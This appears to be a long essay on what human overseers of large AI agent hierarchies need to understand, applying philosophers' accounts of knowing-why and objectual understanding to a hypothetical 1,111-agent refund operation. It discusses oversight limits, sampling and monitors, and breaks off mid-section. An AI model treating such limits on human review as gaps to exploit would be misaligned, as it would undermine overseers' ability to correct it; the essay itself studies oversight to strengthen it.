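# What It Means to Understand a Large Hierarchy of AI Agents: Philosophical Accounts of Understanding and Human Oversight

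## The overseer's problem and the three kinds of understanding

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats the cycle. In an agent hierarchy, AI agents give tasks to other AI agents over several levels, with people at the top. An overseer is a person responsible for noticing, diagnosing and correcting what such a hierarchy does. European law already requires human overseers for some AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a paper that draws on computer science, law, psychology and philosophy, counts oversight as effective when it makes harms rarer and less severe.

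To achieve that, the overseer has to understand the hierarchy in some sense. Philosophers distinguish between knowing that something happened, understanding why it happened, and understanding the whole system in which it happened. Which of these an overseer needs is an open question, because most of the philosophy is about other things, such as spilled coffee, rusting metal and the orbits of the planets. Any link to AI agents that isn't attributed to a named source extends the philosophers' views and doesn't appear in their work.

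Large hierarchies already exist. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic that took 28.7 hours to reproduce a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check. The structure was shallow, with one lead agent and 999 helpers. No researcher steered the work, though the surrounding software sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

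Cursor, a maker of coding tools, used more levels to build a web browser. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a root planner that divides the job among subplanners, which can divide their parts further, and workers at the bottom that finish single tasks with no view of the larger system. Cursor arrived at this design by trial and error. When 20 equal agents coordinated through a shared file, their combined output fell to that of one to three agents, and none took on the big tasks. The layered version ran for a week without human intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour. Someone reading one commit a minute would have seen 6% of them. A later Cursor system reached 1,000 commits a second, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, so the same reader would see one in 60,000.

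### A refund operation with 1,111 agents

Suppose a retailer hands its refund claims to AI agents. One top agent directs 10 managers, each manager directs 10 team leads, and each team lead directs 10 case agents. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 agents. Only the case agents decide claims, 100 a day each, so the operation produces 100,000 decisions a day. The setting is plausible, since *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses an internal claims-processing pipeline as its example of a system in which one organisation controls every agent.

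A person who reads 200 decisions a day sees 0.2% of the total. Add one more level of ten, so that each case agent becomes the head of ten others and leaves the deciding to them, and the same person sees 0.02%. In general:

share read = r / (m × b^d)

Here r is the number of decisions the person reads in a day, m the number each bottom agent makes, b the number of agents directly under each agent, and d the number of levels below the top one. For the refund operation, the share of decisions the person reads is 200 / (100 × 10³) = 0.002. Every added level divides that share by b. Reading everything would take 500 people at the present size and 5,000 after the extra level.

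The reader can still estimate the overall refusal rate fairly well from 200 of the 100,000 decisions if they are drawn at random, because the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. If the agents refuse 8% of claims, she should find about 16 refusals among the 200, and if they refuse 20%, she should find about 40. She would probably notice the difference within a day. She could easily miss a problem confined to one agent, though. If a faulty case agent makes 100 of the 100,000 decisions, there is about an 82% chance that she reads none of them that day. Even an accurate count of refusals also doesn't explain what produced them.

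In management theory, the span of control is the number of subordinates one manager can direct effectively. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, say it is crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee. The refund overseer formally has a span of one, since she instructs only the top agent. Her difficulty comes from the depth of the hierarchy below that agent. Tomašev and colleagues warn that as chains of delegation lengthen, small misreadings of what someone wanted can spread from agent to agent, because each agent carries out any request that breaks no hard rule.

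Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the same problem in ordinary agent use. Agents generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them, and even a simple question, such as why an agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice. They conclude that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. Software can do some of the reviewing. In Anthropic's Fermat run, a classifier checked every command before it ran and an offline monitor reviewed every action the team took, but someone still has to make sense of the monitor's reports.

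Four quantities are enough to describe what goes wrong in the refund operation:

- C, the cost target: how much the operation must save, so that a higher target means tighter spending.
- T, the strictness of the refund rule that the case agents apply.
- E, the number of claims per thousand that go to another agent for second review.
- R, the percentage of claims refused.

C affects T and E, and T affects R, but E does not affect R. One week the company raises the cost target, and the refusal rate rises from 8% to 20%, which adds 12,000 refusals a day.

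### Knowing that, understanding why, understanding the whole

In *Understanding*, the philosopher Stephen Grimm (2009) uses grammar to distinguish three kinds of understanding, with an example of each: Mary understands that her class starts in an hour, Mary understands why the coffee spilled, and Mary understands the New York City subway system. In the first example, "understands" means nearly the same as "knows", adding at most a hint that the speaker is open to correction.

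Knowing-that is knowledge of a single fact. An overseer has it when she reads on a dashboard that refusals have risen from 8% to 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who knows that it is raining just by opening their eyes, with no idea why it rains or when it will stop. Likewise, the overseer can know that refusals have risen without having heard of the cost target.

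Understanding-why is understanding why a particular fact holds or a particular event happened. In the refund case, the overseer has it if she sees that the higher cost target tightened the rule and that the tighter rule produced the extra refusals. Grimm emphasizes alternatives. To understand why a cup spilled when someone's knee knocked the table is to see what made the difference between its spilling and its staying upright. Similarly, the overseer wants to know why refusals are at 20% rather than 8%, as they used to be. The fact that some claims are fraudulent might explain why refusals are not at zero, but it would not explain last week's increase.

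Objectual understanding is understanding a subject, phenomenon or system as a whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* credits the epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig with an influential version of the three-way division. For Kvanvig, understanding is objectual when the verb "understand" takes a subject matter as its object, as in understanding the presidency or politics. For Grimm, the object is a structure whose parts depend on one another. He points to the ordinary remark that Paul may know a lot about Congress but doesn't really know Congress, meaning that Paul has the facts but lacks a sense of how the parts work together. An overseer who had memorised a month of daily reports could similarly lack a sense of how the parts of the hierarchy work together.

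In the refund operation, an overseer can have either of the last two kinds of understanding without the other. She might correctly trace the rise in refusals from C through T to R without knowing what second review does, or what would happen if a product recall doubled the number of claims. She would understand why one event happened but little about the system. Her colleague might know very well how the whole operation works and still be unable to explain last week's rise, because nobody told him that the target had changed.

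Many philosophers think that both understanding-why and objectual understanding require grasping, a mental hold on connections that goes beyond belief. Suppose a trustworthy engineer tells the overseer that refusals rose because of the cost target. She believes it, and on most views she now knows it. But she may not be able to say whether half the increase in the target would also have raised refusals, or whether they would have stayed at 8% if someone had frozen the refund rule. Grimm asks similar questions about the coffee: whether a harder knock would also have spilled it, and whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. He argues that a person can learn the cause from reliable testimony and still be unable to answer them.

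He explains the missing ability by comparing it to physical grasping. One can grasp a baseball by closing one's fingers round it, and one can grasp a simple system of levers by working it and watching what moves. Mental grasping resembles working the levers. It is the ability to anticipate how a change in one part of a system will lead, or fail to lead, to changes in another. An overseer also needs to foresee when a change will have no effect, for example that sending more claims to second review will not change how many are refused. Some philosophers deny that this ability goes beyond ordinary knowledge. Emily Sullivan argues that even knowing that a traffic light is red involves an ability, since the knower would have got the colour right had it been different.

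### The return of understanding, and the trouble with the feeling

Steady debate about these distinctions is recent, but the interest behind them is old. The Greek word *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge", may be closer to "understanding". Julia Annas, a scholar of ancient philosophy, notes that for Plato the person who has it holds a systematic view of things and not just a collection of truths. Later philosophers turned to knowledge of single propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two possible reasons: the rise of scepticism in the Hellenistic period, and the European wars of religion, which made it urgent to tell good individual claims from bad ones.

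Epistemologists returned to understanding at the end of the twentieth century. Catherine Elgin argued that the great achievements of science and art make little sense if we assume they aim only at knowledge. Linda Zagzebski started from intellectual virtues, the excellences of a mind, and thought it one-sided to tie them only to knowledge, since people also value understanding and wisdom. Kvanvig argued that understanding, unlike knowledge, is worth more than any of its parts, such as truth or justification.

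Suspicion, more than neglect, discouraged philosophers of science from studying understanding. Much of it came from Carl Hempel, who did a great deal to make explanation a respectable subject in the field. On his model, one explains why a metal bar rusted by deriving the rusting from a law and the conditions at the time, such as moisture in the air. The explanation doesn't depend on whether anyone feels enlightened by it. In Hempel's day, "understanding" suggested a private sense of familiarity, and he saw that a bad answer can supply that sense as well as a good one. Such an answer may clear up the questioner's puzzlement without meeting Hempel's demand that science's account of the world be "capable of objective test". Conspiracy theories, for example, satisfy their believers. A correct explanation can also fail to satisfy its audience.

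Hempel's observation is sound, but it is an objection only to the feeling of understanding. Michael Friedman replied in 1974 that a psychological element does not make understanding merely subjective. Knowledge also has a psychological element, belief, and few people think knowledge is merely subjective. Jaegwon Kim added that people look for explanations because they want to understand, so a theory of explanation that leaves out understanding fails to account for the purpose of explanation. Henk de Regt distinguished the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

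In an example of Grimm's, a shaman in a coffee shop sees a cup spill and believes that he willed it to. He has reasons for the belief, since people have humoured him for years. The belief fits his other beliefs, and he can even answer questions about what would have happened if he hadn't willed the spill. He thinks the cup would have stayed upright. Grimm grants him subjective understanding, which is a grasp of a picture that coheres with his other beliefs. He lacks objective understanding because that also requires the picture to be more or less correct, and his is wrong.

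An overseer can end up in the shaman's position without holding any eccentric beliefs. Because C affects both E and T, the rate of second review changes in the same week as the refusals. She sees the two move together and concludes that second review is driving the refusals, and everything on her screen is consistent with that conclusion. Mitchell and colleagues do not use de Regt's terms, but they cite evidence that people who work with AI rely on similarly weak signs. Some users took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan.

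In ordinary speech, people already distinguish between understanding something and only thinking they do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who says after a poor grade that she thought she understood the subject but now sees that she didn't. The overseer would have to say the same after restoring the old rate of second review and seeing refusals stay at 20%.

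## From knowing that something happened to understanding why

If an overseer learns from a trustworthy engineer that the cost target caused the extra refusals, she knows why refusals rose, in the ordinary sense that she can correctly say what caused the increase. Philosophers disagree about whether she also understands why. Some think understanding requires something this knowledge doesn't guarantee. Others think understanding why is just knowledge, so if she doesn't understand, there must be something she doesn't yet know.

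### The house fire and the litmus paper

Duncan Pritchard's example of a house fire is the standard case for distinguishing knowing why something happened from understanding why. A family comes home to find that their house has burned down. The child asks the fire chief why, and the chief says it was faulty wiring. The chief is reliable and the child understands his words, so the child now knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. On the usual analysis, knowing why something happened is just knowing that it happened because of such and such, so the child knows why. But Pritchard, quoted in Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, says that the child "has no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire". It seems wrong to say that the child understands why the house burned down.

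Skow (2018), in *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)*, also denies that knowing the answer to a why-question is enough for understanding. Such an answer can contain very little. A pupil who dips litmus paper in acid knows that it turned red because she put it in acid, but she may have no idea what acid does to the dye. (The dye molecules pick up hydrogen ions, which changes the colours of light they absorb.) Nobody had to tell her the cause, so the gap between knowing why and understanding isn't limited to things people learn from others.

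The pupil and the child can't answer a further kind of question: "What does that have to do with it?" Lawler, in *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, takes this question from Skow's earlier work. If Suzy threw a rock because Billy has been ignoring her, one can still ask what his ignoring her had to do with it. In another of Skow's examples, a rock hits the ground at 4.4 metres per second because someone dropped it from a height of one metre. A law of gravitation connects the height to the speed. For a short fall, the speed is v = √(2gh), where h is the height and g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. A person who knows the law can work out that a drop from two metres would end at about 6.3 metres per second, which a person who knows only the cause of the first result can't do.

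The child in the house fire case doesn't know much about wiring, but Pritchard has another case in which the person knows the subject well. Kate, a competent chemist, learns from a specialist that introducing oxygen caused a certain reaction. She knows what oxygen is, but she doesn't understand why it should have this effect on these substances. Lawler adds a researcher who establishes by reliable tests that oxygen was the decisive factor but can only guess how it worked. Scientists often identify a cause before they can explain how it works. An overseer could be in the same position if she restored the old cost target for half the refund operation and saw refusals drop there. She would have found the cause herself, but she still wouldn't know that the target affects refusals through the refund rule.

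### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills has given the most detailed account of what such people lack. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms, and that someone believes this because a reliable authority told him so. He may still be unable to say whether it is wrong to eat fish, or animals reared in better conditions. Hills concludes that he knows why eating meat is wrong but does not understand why.

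On her view, a person who understands why something is so believes the correct reason and, in suitable circumstances, can do six things. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, gives the list in full. Applied to the rise in refusals, it comes to this:

1. **Follow someone else's explanation.** The engineer says that the higher target led the case agents to apply a stricter rule, and that under the stricter rule more claims failed. The overseer sees how each step leads to the next.
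2. **Explain it in her own words.** She can tell the head of customer service why more people are being turned down, without repeating the engineer's sentence.
3. **Infer the outcome from the reason.** Had she heard on Monday only that the target was going up, she would have expected more refusals.
4. **Infer a similar outcome from a similar reason.** If the company reverses half the increase in the target, she expects refusals to fall below 20%.
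5. **Give the right reason when she meets the outcome.** Faced with the jump on her dashboard, she points to the target and the rule. She passes over second review, though it changed in the same week.
6. **Give the right reason for a similar outcome.** In the spring refusals drop to 5%, and she works out that the company has cut the target and the case agents have relaxed the rule.

Hills calls these abilities together "cognitive control". Someone who had only memorised the engineer's sentence could manage part of the list by answering "refusals" to "target" and "target" to "refusals". She would fail on the half-reversed target and the fall to 5%, because the sentence covers neither. Those two items are the useful ones for an overseer, since next month's problem will rarely be exactly the same as this month's.

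The requirement to explain in one's own words is easier to doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grimm has since argued that understanding can be inarticulate. An experienced operator might reliably tell which change caused which result but explain it badly. Hills would have to deny that the operator fully understands, which seems harsh if the operator gets the new cases right.

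### Is understanding why a kind of knowledge?

The traditional answer is yes. The philosopher of science Peter Lipton described understanding as "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, defends that answer against epistemologists who had come to reject it. Understanding needs truth, as knowledge does: someone who blames a pulled plug for a refrigerator that a short circuit broke doesn't understand why it stopped. (Grimm also argues that luck can spoil understanding as it spoils knowledge, which Hills and Pritchard partly dispute.)

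Grimm finds it harder to explain the mental side of understanding as knowledge. To believe something is, roughly, to assent to it, and assent seems too little for understanding. When all the gauges in his 1991 Volkswagen stop working, a mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. He has every reason to believe this, but no idea how a bad switch could stop a speedometer from working. His solution is that some beliefs involve more than assent. You can accept that 207 + 86 = 293 because a calculator shows it, or you can see that the sum couldn't be anything else. Both are knowledge, but only the second involves grasping. Grimm suggests that understanding why is knowledge of this second kind.

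That gives Grimm a reply to the house fire example. The child might simply accept the chief's explanation and be able to repeat it. Or he might see that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. In that case, Grimm says, he does understand why it burned down, only less well than the fire chief does. Grimm compares this with his own understanding of why his eyes water when he chops onions. He thinks he understands that the onions cause it, not the time of day or the colour of his shirt. A chemist could add that chopping releases certain sulphur compounds, and could predict that an onion bred without them would cause no tears. The chemist understands more, but it would be odd to say that Grimm understands nothing. If any understanding required the chemistry, someone could insist that it also required the underlying physics, and most of what people ordinarily think they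 understand would no longer count as understanding.

The onion case is a good argument against requiring knowledge of the full mechanism, but it gives less support to the claim that the child understands why the fire happened. Grimm has presumably chopped many onions, in different clothes and at different times of day, and can rule out other causes from his own experience, while the child has only one sentence about one fire to go on.

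Lawler reports that Paulina Sliwa uses the same case to argue for the other side. Suppose the child has no idea what faulty wiring is, so that for all he knows it could be lightning, arson, or a house bursting into flames by itself. Then he doesn't understand why the house burned down, but he doesn't know that faulty wiring caused it either. He knows only that the cause was something grown-ups call "faulty wiring". Sliwa says that if we give him enough of an idea to know the cause, we thereby give him some understanding. Lawler answers that Pritchard's child does know roughly what faulty wiring is, but not which of the several ways wiring can start a fire happened here. Kate's case supports Lawler, since a chemist surely grasps the word "oxygen".

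Lawler also doubts that knowing a cause always brings even the small amount of understanding that Grimm describes. In one example, Anne shoots Carl dead, but Bob would have done it if she hadn't. Carl died because Anne shot him, but he would have died even without her shot. So someone can know that her shot killed him without believing that he would otherwise have lived. Similarly, most people cannot say how the financial crisis of 2007–2008 would have gone under different conditions, but many of them know that it happened partly because a housing bubble burst. Lawler calls knowledge of a cause without any true belief about what connects it to the effect "shallow" knowledge-why.

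Khalifa takes a more deflationary view in *EMU Defended*, where he breaks understanding why into three pieces of ordinary knowledge. A person must know that the event happened, that the explaining fact is true, and that some particular link correctly connects them. Understanding also involves abilities, but only the reliable ones that people already use to find out which explanation is correct, such as running a controlled experiment or comparing how simple and how broad two hypotheses are. Elsewhere he calls these abilities "especially unspecial". Mark Newman had objected with the example of a person who has learned by rote that a difference in air pressure above and below the wing explains why an aeroplane flies, but who cannot explain how a hang-glider stays up. Khalifa replies that she simply knows less than someone who can. That person also knows the explanation for the hang-glider,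 and probably knows in more detail how the pressure difference produces lift.

Khalifa is closer to Pritchard here than the labels suggest. Kate and the child lack the link that Khalifa requires, or have it only in the barest outline. Both he and Pritchard can say that the child falls short, but they disagree about whether learning more facts would be enough.

Sullivan argues that abilities don't set understanding apart from knowledge, because knowledge takes abilities too. A good detective can tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, and that is how he knows that his client's wife is having an affair. Morita thinks this argument confuses using an ability to gain knowledge with acquiring an ability by understanding. In one example, Alice reads in a chemistry textbook that an ammonia molecule is polar, with its electric charge unevenly distributed, because it is shaped like a pyramid.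 She knows this because she was able to judge that the book is reliable. But if she is told that a water molecule is bent, she may be unable to conclude that water is polar too, and her ability to judge textbooks doesn't help her do so.

Xingming Hu gives an example that is harder for Morita to answer. A child says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but she can't say what would have happened if she hadn't. She doesn't seem to know that the push moved the car. Morita replies that the question tests whether she has the concept of a cause, which she needs before she can know that one thing caused another.

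The distinction counts against Sullivan's view. An overseer can't use her skill at picking a reliable engineer to work out how next month's target will affect refusals. The distinction is weaker against Khalifa, who can say that Alice is missing a fact. The uneven charges of the bonds cancel out in a symmetrical molecule but not in a lopsided one, and once Alice has learned this, she has a fair chance with water. Hills can answer that Alice still has to apply the fact to a molecule the book didn't mention, and that she might memorise this fact as she memorised the first one. The two sides are then arguing about whether someone who can't use a general fact can really know it, which is a question about knowledge as much as about understanding.

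Some of the remaining disagreement may come from treating understanding as all or nothing. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, develops a logic in which it has levels. It builds on earlier formulas for the difference between knowing why and understanding why:

knowing why φ: there is a t such that K(t : φ)

understanding why φ: there are t₁ and t₂ such that K(t₂ : (t₁ : φ))

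K means the person knows what follows, and t : φ means t explains φ. Understanding therefore takes a second explanation, t₂, of why the first one, t₁, explains φ. For the refund operation, φ is the rise in refusals, t₁ is the higher cost target and t₂ is the fact that a higher target makes the case agents apply a stricter rule. In the new logic, knowing why counts as minimal understanding, level 1. Everyday understanding is level 2, a working scientist's is higher, and ideal understanding would meet every finite level. The level people expect depends on the setting. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may count as understanding this in a classroom but not in an astrophysics seminar. The logic doesn't specify what makes one standard stricter than another, so someone still has to decide what level a given overseer needs.

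### What an overseer gains from being told the cause

Being told the correct cause is very useful to the overseer. If the company is willing to restore the old cost target, she can ask for that, and refusals in the refund operation will return to 8% whether or not she understands anything more. She has also stopped blaming second review.

If the company wants to keep the savings, an overseer who knows only that the cost target caused the rise in refusals sees a choice between savings and fair refunds, and may not notice another option. An overseer who also knows that the target acts through the refund rule can propose keeping the old rule and finding the money elsewhere. Lawler's point about back-up causes also applies. If the fraud department had been about to order the same stricter rule anyway, refusals would still have risen because of the target, but restoring the old target wouldn't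 bring them down.

Khalifa would say that this overseer doesn't know the link between target and refusals, and Hills would say that she lacks control over it. Which of them is right makes little difference to deciding whether she is fit to act, because on both views she isn't ready to choose a remedy, and both philosophers would find this out by asking her much the same questions.

This matters more for how the company should prepare her. If she lacks knowledge, a fuller report might be enough, and the engineer could simply add a sentence about the refund rule. If she lacks an ability, she also needs practice on cases that the report doesn't cover, and philosophers disagree about how far understanding can be passed on by telling alone. The fuller report takes little work and is plainly worth having. But she could memorize the longer explanation as easily as the short one, so it would be unwise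 to assume that she understands without testing her on a new case.

People who learn the correct cause of an event may stop asking how it produced the event. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Pritchard expects someone who learns from a reliable source that the Moon's gravity causes the tides to keep asking questions until she sees how the two are connected. That is reasonable to expect of a curious person with time to spare, but an overseer responsible for 100,000 decisions a day has a strong reason to write "cost target" in the incident log and move on.

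The log entry could also mislead her colleagues. Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, argues that people have the concept of understanding why because it helps them identify good explainers. If her colleagues think the entry means she understands the rise, they will bring her the next question about refusals, and she will have to pass it on to the engineer.

### Computer-checked proofs

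A recent proof in mathematics is a large example of people knowing that something is true while still having to work out why. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that certain zeros of a function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, all lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

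Suppose instead that an AI system writes a ten-million-line proof of a conjecture that no person had proved, and a computer checks every line. People would then know that the conjecture is true, but perhaps nobody could explain why.

Working through the proof line by line wouldn't necessarily help. Grimm imagines a student whose teacher tells him that a certain proof explains a theorem. When the student doesn't follow, the teacher adds that the key is one element's being divisible by another. The student accepts this, and every further step, on the teacher's word. Grimm thinks the student could accept any number of steps this way without grasping how the theorem depends on the proof. A proof checker accepts steps in much the same way, though without the mistakes a tired student would make. A person who trusts the checker on all ten million lines is no better able than Grimm's student to see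 what makes the theorem true.

A shorter proof would help more. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need about nine and a half years to read ten million lines, but only about five weeks to read 100,000. A specialist could at least look for the main ideas in the shorter version. But a computer check would establish only that the proof is correct, not which lines contain those ideas. To explain the proof, someone would have to find those lines and show, for instance, where the argument would fail for a similar but false statement.

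A mathematician who finds a proof has usually learned a lot about why the theorem is true and can teach it to others, so a solved problem is fairly good evidence that someone understands the solution. It is much weaker evidence if a machine produced the correct proof and no person has grasped it.

Someone who only wants to use the theorem doesn't need that understanding, because the checker has verified that the theorem is true. The refund overseer has no equivalent checker. A program could confirm that each of the 12,000 extra refusals a day follows the stricter rule, but not that the company should be applying that rule. She can't ask whether it should until she knows that the rule is what changed.

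## Understanding a system as a whole

Once an overseer can explain the rise in refusals, the finance director may ask what would happen if the company halved second review, or an engineer may ask whether the managers can safely run on a different language model. She can't answer either question from that explanation. She needs objectual understanding, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Some think she has to see how her pieces of information fit together. Others think she has to grasp what depends on what in the operation itself.

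### Information that fits together

*Understanding and Transparency* (Grimm 2015) quotes Kvanvig's claim that understanding is distinctive in how a person "combines pieces of information into a unified body". One piece may explain another, entail it or make it more probable. The central pieces must be true, though a few peripheral ones can be false, and the person must not think her evidence is flawed. In 2003 Kvanvig held that someone could meet all these conditions by luck.

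Understanding a subject requires grasping the explanations of its facts, where they exist. Khalifa (2013), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, illustrates this with an economist who understands the Argentine crisis of 2001–2002. She must grasp that the crisis happened because Argentina had pegged the peso to the US dollar. She can settle for seeing what follows from a fact, or how likely other facts make it, only if the fact has no explanation.

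An overseer with a month of daily reports would meet Kvanvig's standard if she saw how the reports bear on one another. When she reads of a higher cost target, she should expect a report of more refusals, and she should recognise a jump in second review as another sign of the same change. This is clearly better than memorising the reports. But coherence isn't enough by itself, because Grimm's shaman also has a coherent theory of the coffee spill. Kvanvig rules him out by requiring that the theory be true.

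The main rival view starts from the system. In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén warns against confusing a phenomenon with a theory about it. Someone can understand the phlogiston theory of heat perfectly, including how its claims support one another, and still understand little about heat, because the theory is badly wrong. Likewise, an overseer could master the written instructions of all 1,111 agents and still not know how the refund operation works, if the agents don't follow them.

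Kvanvig could reply that she then has false information about the operation. But even true information that fits together can leave out what she most needs. An overseer who knows only that second review and refusals rise together has correctly connected two facts. She may still expect refusals to fall when she cuts second review, though she doesn't know whether second review causes them.

### Dellsén's dependency models

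On Dellsén's account, a person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a dependency model of it that is accurate and comprehensive enough. The more accurate and comprehensive the model, the better she understands. The phenomenon can be anything from a quark to a machine, a mind or an economy.

A model is a structure together with a key that specifies what each part stands for. The Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to describe populations of predators and prey, are only mathematics until someone specifies that one letter stands for the number of hares and another for the number of lynx. A dependency model represents what depends on what in a system, and also what doesn't. A simple example is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, where a missing arrow means that one thing doesn't directly cause another. Some dependence isn't causal. Xanthippe became a widow because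 Socrates died, but his death didn't cause her widowhood in the way that a knock causes a spill.

Dellsén uses "grasp" as a placeholder for whatever connects a mind to such a model, so he takes no side on whether grasping is an ability or just more knowledge. Grimm thinks it is the ability to anticipate changes. He describes maps much like Dellsén's models and calls them "mobile" because each variable can take different values, so accepting an expert's map as correct isn't enough to grasp it.

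A dependency model is less accurate if it gets a dependence wrong, and less comprehensive if it leaves one out. Suppose an overseer's model of the refund operation has one arrow from the cost target to the refund rule and another from the rule to refusals. Both arrows are correct, but the model leaves out second review. If she adds a guess that second review causes refusals, the model covers more but is less accurate. Dellsén thinks a person can sometimes understand better by giving up some accuracy for enough comprehensiveness, or the other way round. He uses this trade-off to explain why simplified models are useful.

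How good the model must be before we say that someone "understands" depends on the context. Grimm makes a similar guess that a person who gets 40% of a subject's structure right might count as understanding it at a cocktail party but not in an exam. For Dellsén, context also determines which parts of the phenomenon matter. A physician, a psychologist and an ecologist want to know different things about human mating. Context also determines which of the things a phenomenon doesn't depend on are worth knowing about. The 2016 US presidential election didn't depend on the number of grains of sand on an island in the Maldives, but almost nobody understands the election better for knowing that. Without this restriction, an overseer could make her model more comprehensive by listing things that have nothing to do with refunds.

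### Learning that something makes no difference

Dellsén believes that most philosophers who write about scientific understanding think that understanding something requires having an explanation of it. He disagrees, and one of his counterexamples is Galileo's argument about falling bodies.

If heavier things fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one would hold it back, so the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it would have to fall faster. It can't do both, so heavier things don't fall faster. This argument doesn't explain why bodies accelerate as they do, since it leaves open what their acceleration depends on. Yet someone who follows it seems to understand falling a little better than before. On Dellsén's account, this is because their model now shows that acceleration doesn't depend on mass, whereas before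 it either showed that it did or didn't address the question.

Khalifa replies that Galileo's argument only rules out some wrong explanations. He calls what a person gains from this "proto-understanding", and doesn't count it as even minimal understanding, which requires believing an explanation that is at least roughly true. Dellsén answers that people can follow the argument without comparing any explanations. He also admits that he has no independent argument for calling the gain understanding, and relies on how natural it seems to say so.

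Whatever we call the gain, it would stop an overseer from cutting second review to bring refusals down.

### Comparing two overseers

The four refund variables form 12 ordered pairs, and for each pair we can ask whether the column variable depends directly on the row variable.

| | Cost target (C) | Refund rule (T) | Second review (E) | Refusals (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost target (C)** | – | yes | yes | no |
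| **Refund rule (T)** | no | – | no | yes |
| **Second review (E)** | no | no | – | no |
| **Refusals (R)** | no | no | no | – |

The answer is yes for three pairs and no for nine. The cost target affects refusals only through the rule, so the answer for that pair is no.

Suppose Nadia judges four of the 12 pairs and gets all four right, while Omar judges all 12 and gets nine right. Counting pairs is an easy way to illustrate Dellsén's two measures, though he doesn't propose it himself. Nadia scores 100% for accuracy and 33% for comprehensiveness, and Omar scores 75% and 100%. Dellsén's account doesn't settle which of them understands the operation better, because he doesn't say how to weigh one measure against the other.

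We could invent one by subtracting a penalty, k, for each wrong judgement:

score = right answers − k × wrong answers

Nadia scores 4 and Omar scores 9 − 3k, where k is the penalty for false beliefs. Omar leads 6 to 4 when k is 1, but they tie at k = 5/3, and Nadia leads 4 to 3 when k is 2. Someone who thinks false beliefs about the operation are dangerous will choose a high penalty, but Dellsén's definition gives no reason to prefer one number to another.

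The count also doesn't show which errors a person makes. Suppose Omar's three mistakes are thinking that refusals affect the cost target, the rule and second review. He still identifies all three real dependences, and he knows that relaxing the rule would reduce refusals. His colleague Ines answers no to every question in the table, which means she thinks nothing in the operation affects anything else. She also gets nine of the 12 pairs right.

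Dellsén can partly deal with this by appealing to context. If the question is how to reduce refusals, the pairs that bear on refusals matter most, and Ines is wrong about the most important one. Nadia might do best if her four pairs happen to be the three with real dependences and the pair of second review and refusals, which has none. We can then pick out which pairs to look at, but we still can't say how heavily to weigh a mistake about one of them against a gap elsewhere.

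In *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, Baumberger (2019) thinks there is unlikely to be an exact, general rule for comparing how well people understand a subject. He holds that people understand a subject through a theory, which in his broad sense can also be a model or a historical narrative. They understand the subject better the more closely the theory fits the facts, the better they can use it, and the better their reasons for accepting it. For example, suppose two climate scientists work with the same model and have equally good reasons for accepting it. The first can anticipate how changing part of the model would change its results, while the second has to run it on a computer to find out. Baumberger thinks the first scientist understands climate change better.

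How much each of these counts depends on the purpose. For reliable projections of regional climate, a closer fit to the facts can make up for a model being harder to grasp, but in teaching, a good grasp often matters more. A reviewer objected that the account does not rank two people when each does better in a different respect. Baumberger accepts that more needs saying and relies on intuitive judgements about particular cases. This leaves a gap, but a company choosing between Nadia and Omar can fill it by deciding what the job is. Nadia would be safer in a post where she acts alone on a narrow range of problems, while Omar might be more useful where he suggests possible causes and an engineer checks them.

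Baumberger also requires commitment, which means the person must be both able and disposed to use the theory when a question calls for it. An overseer with an accurate and comprehensive theory could still fail this condition. She might draw the correct diagram in a training session and then, when refusals jump, blame second review because it is the first thing on her screen.

### Knowing where the model stops working

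Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, accept that to understand something is to grasp its dependences, but they think Dellsén's two measures can't distinguish a scientist from an interested layperson. A layperson may know that the numbers of hares and lynx affect each other. Her model could be perfectly accurate and leave out nothing that depends on anything else. The scientist's equations also show how the two populations change over time, with a rise in hares followed by a rise in lynx. Linnemann and Michels therefore add a measure of how much of the established scientific model a person's dependency model preserves.

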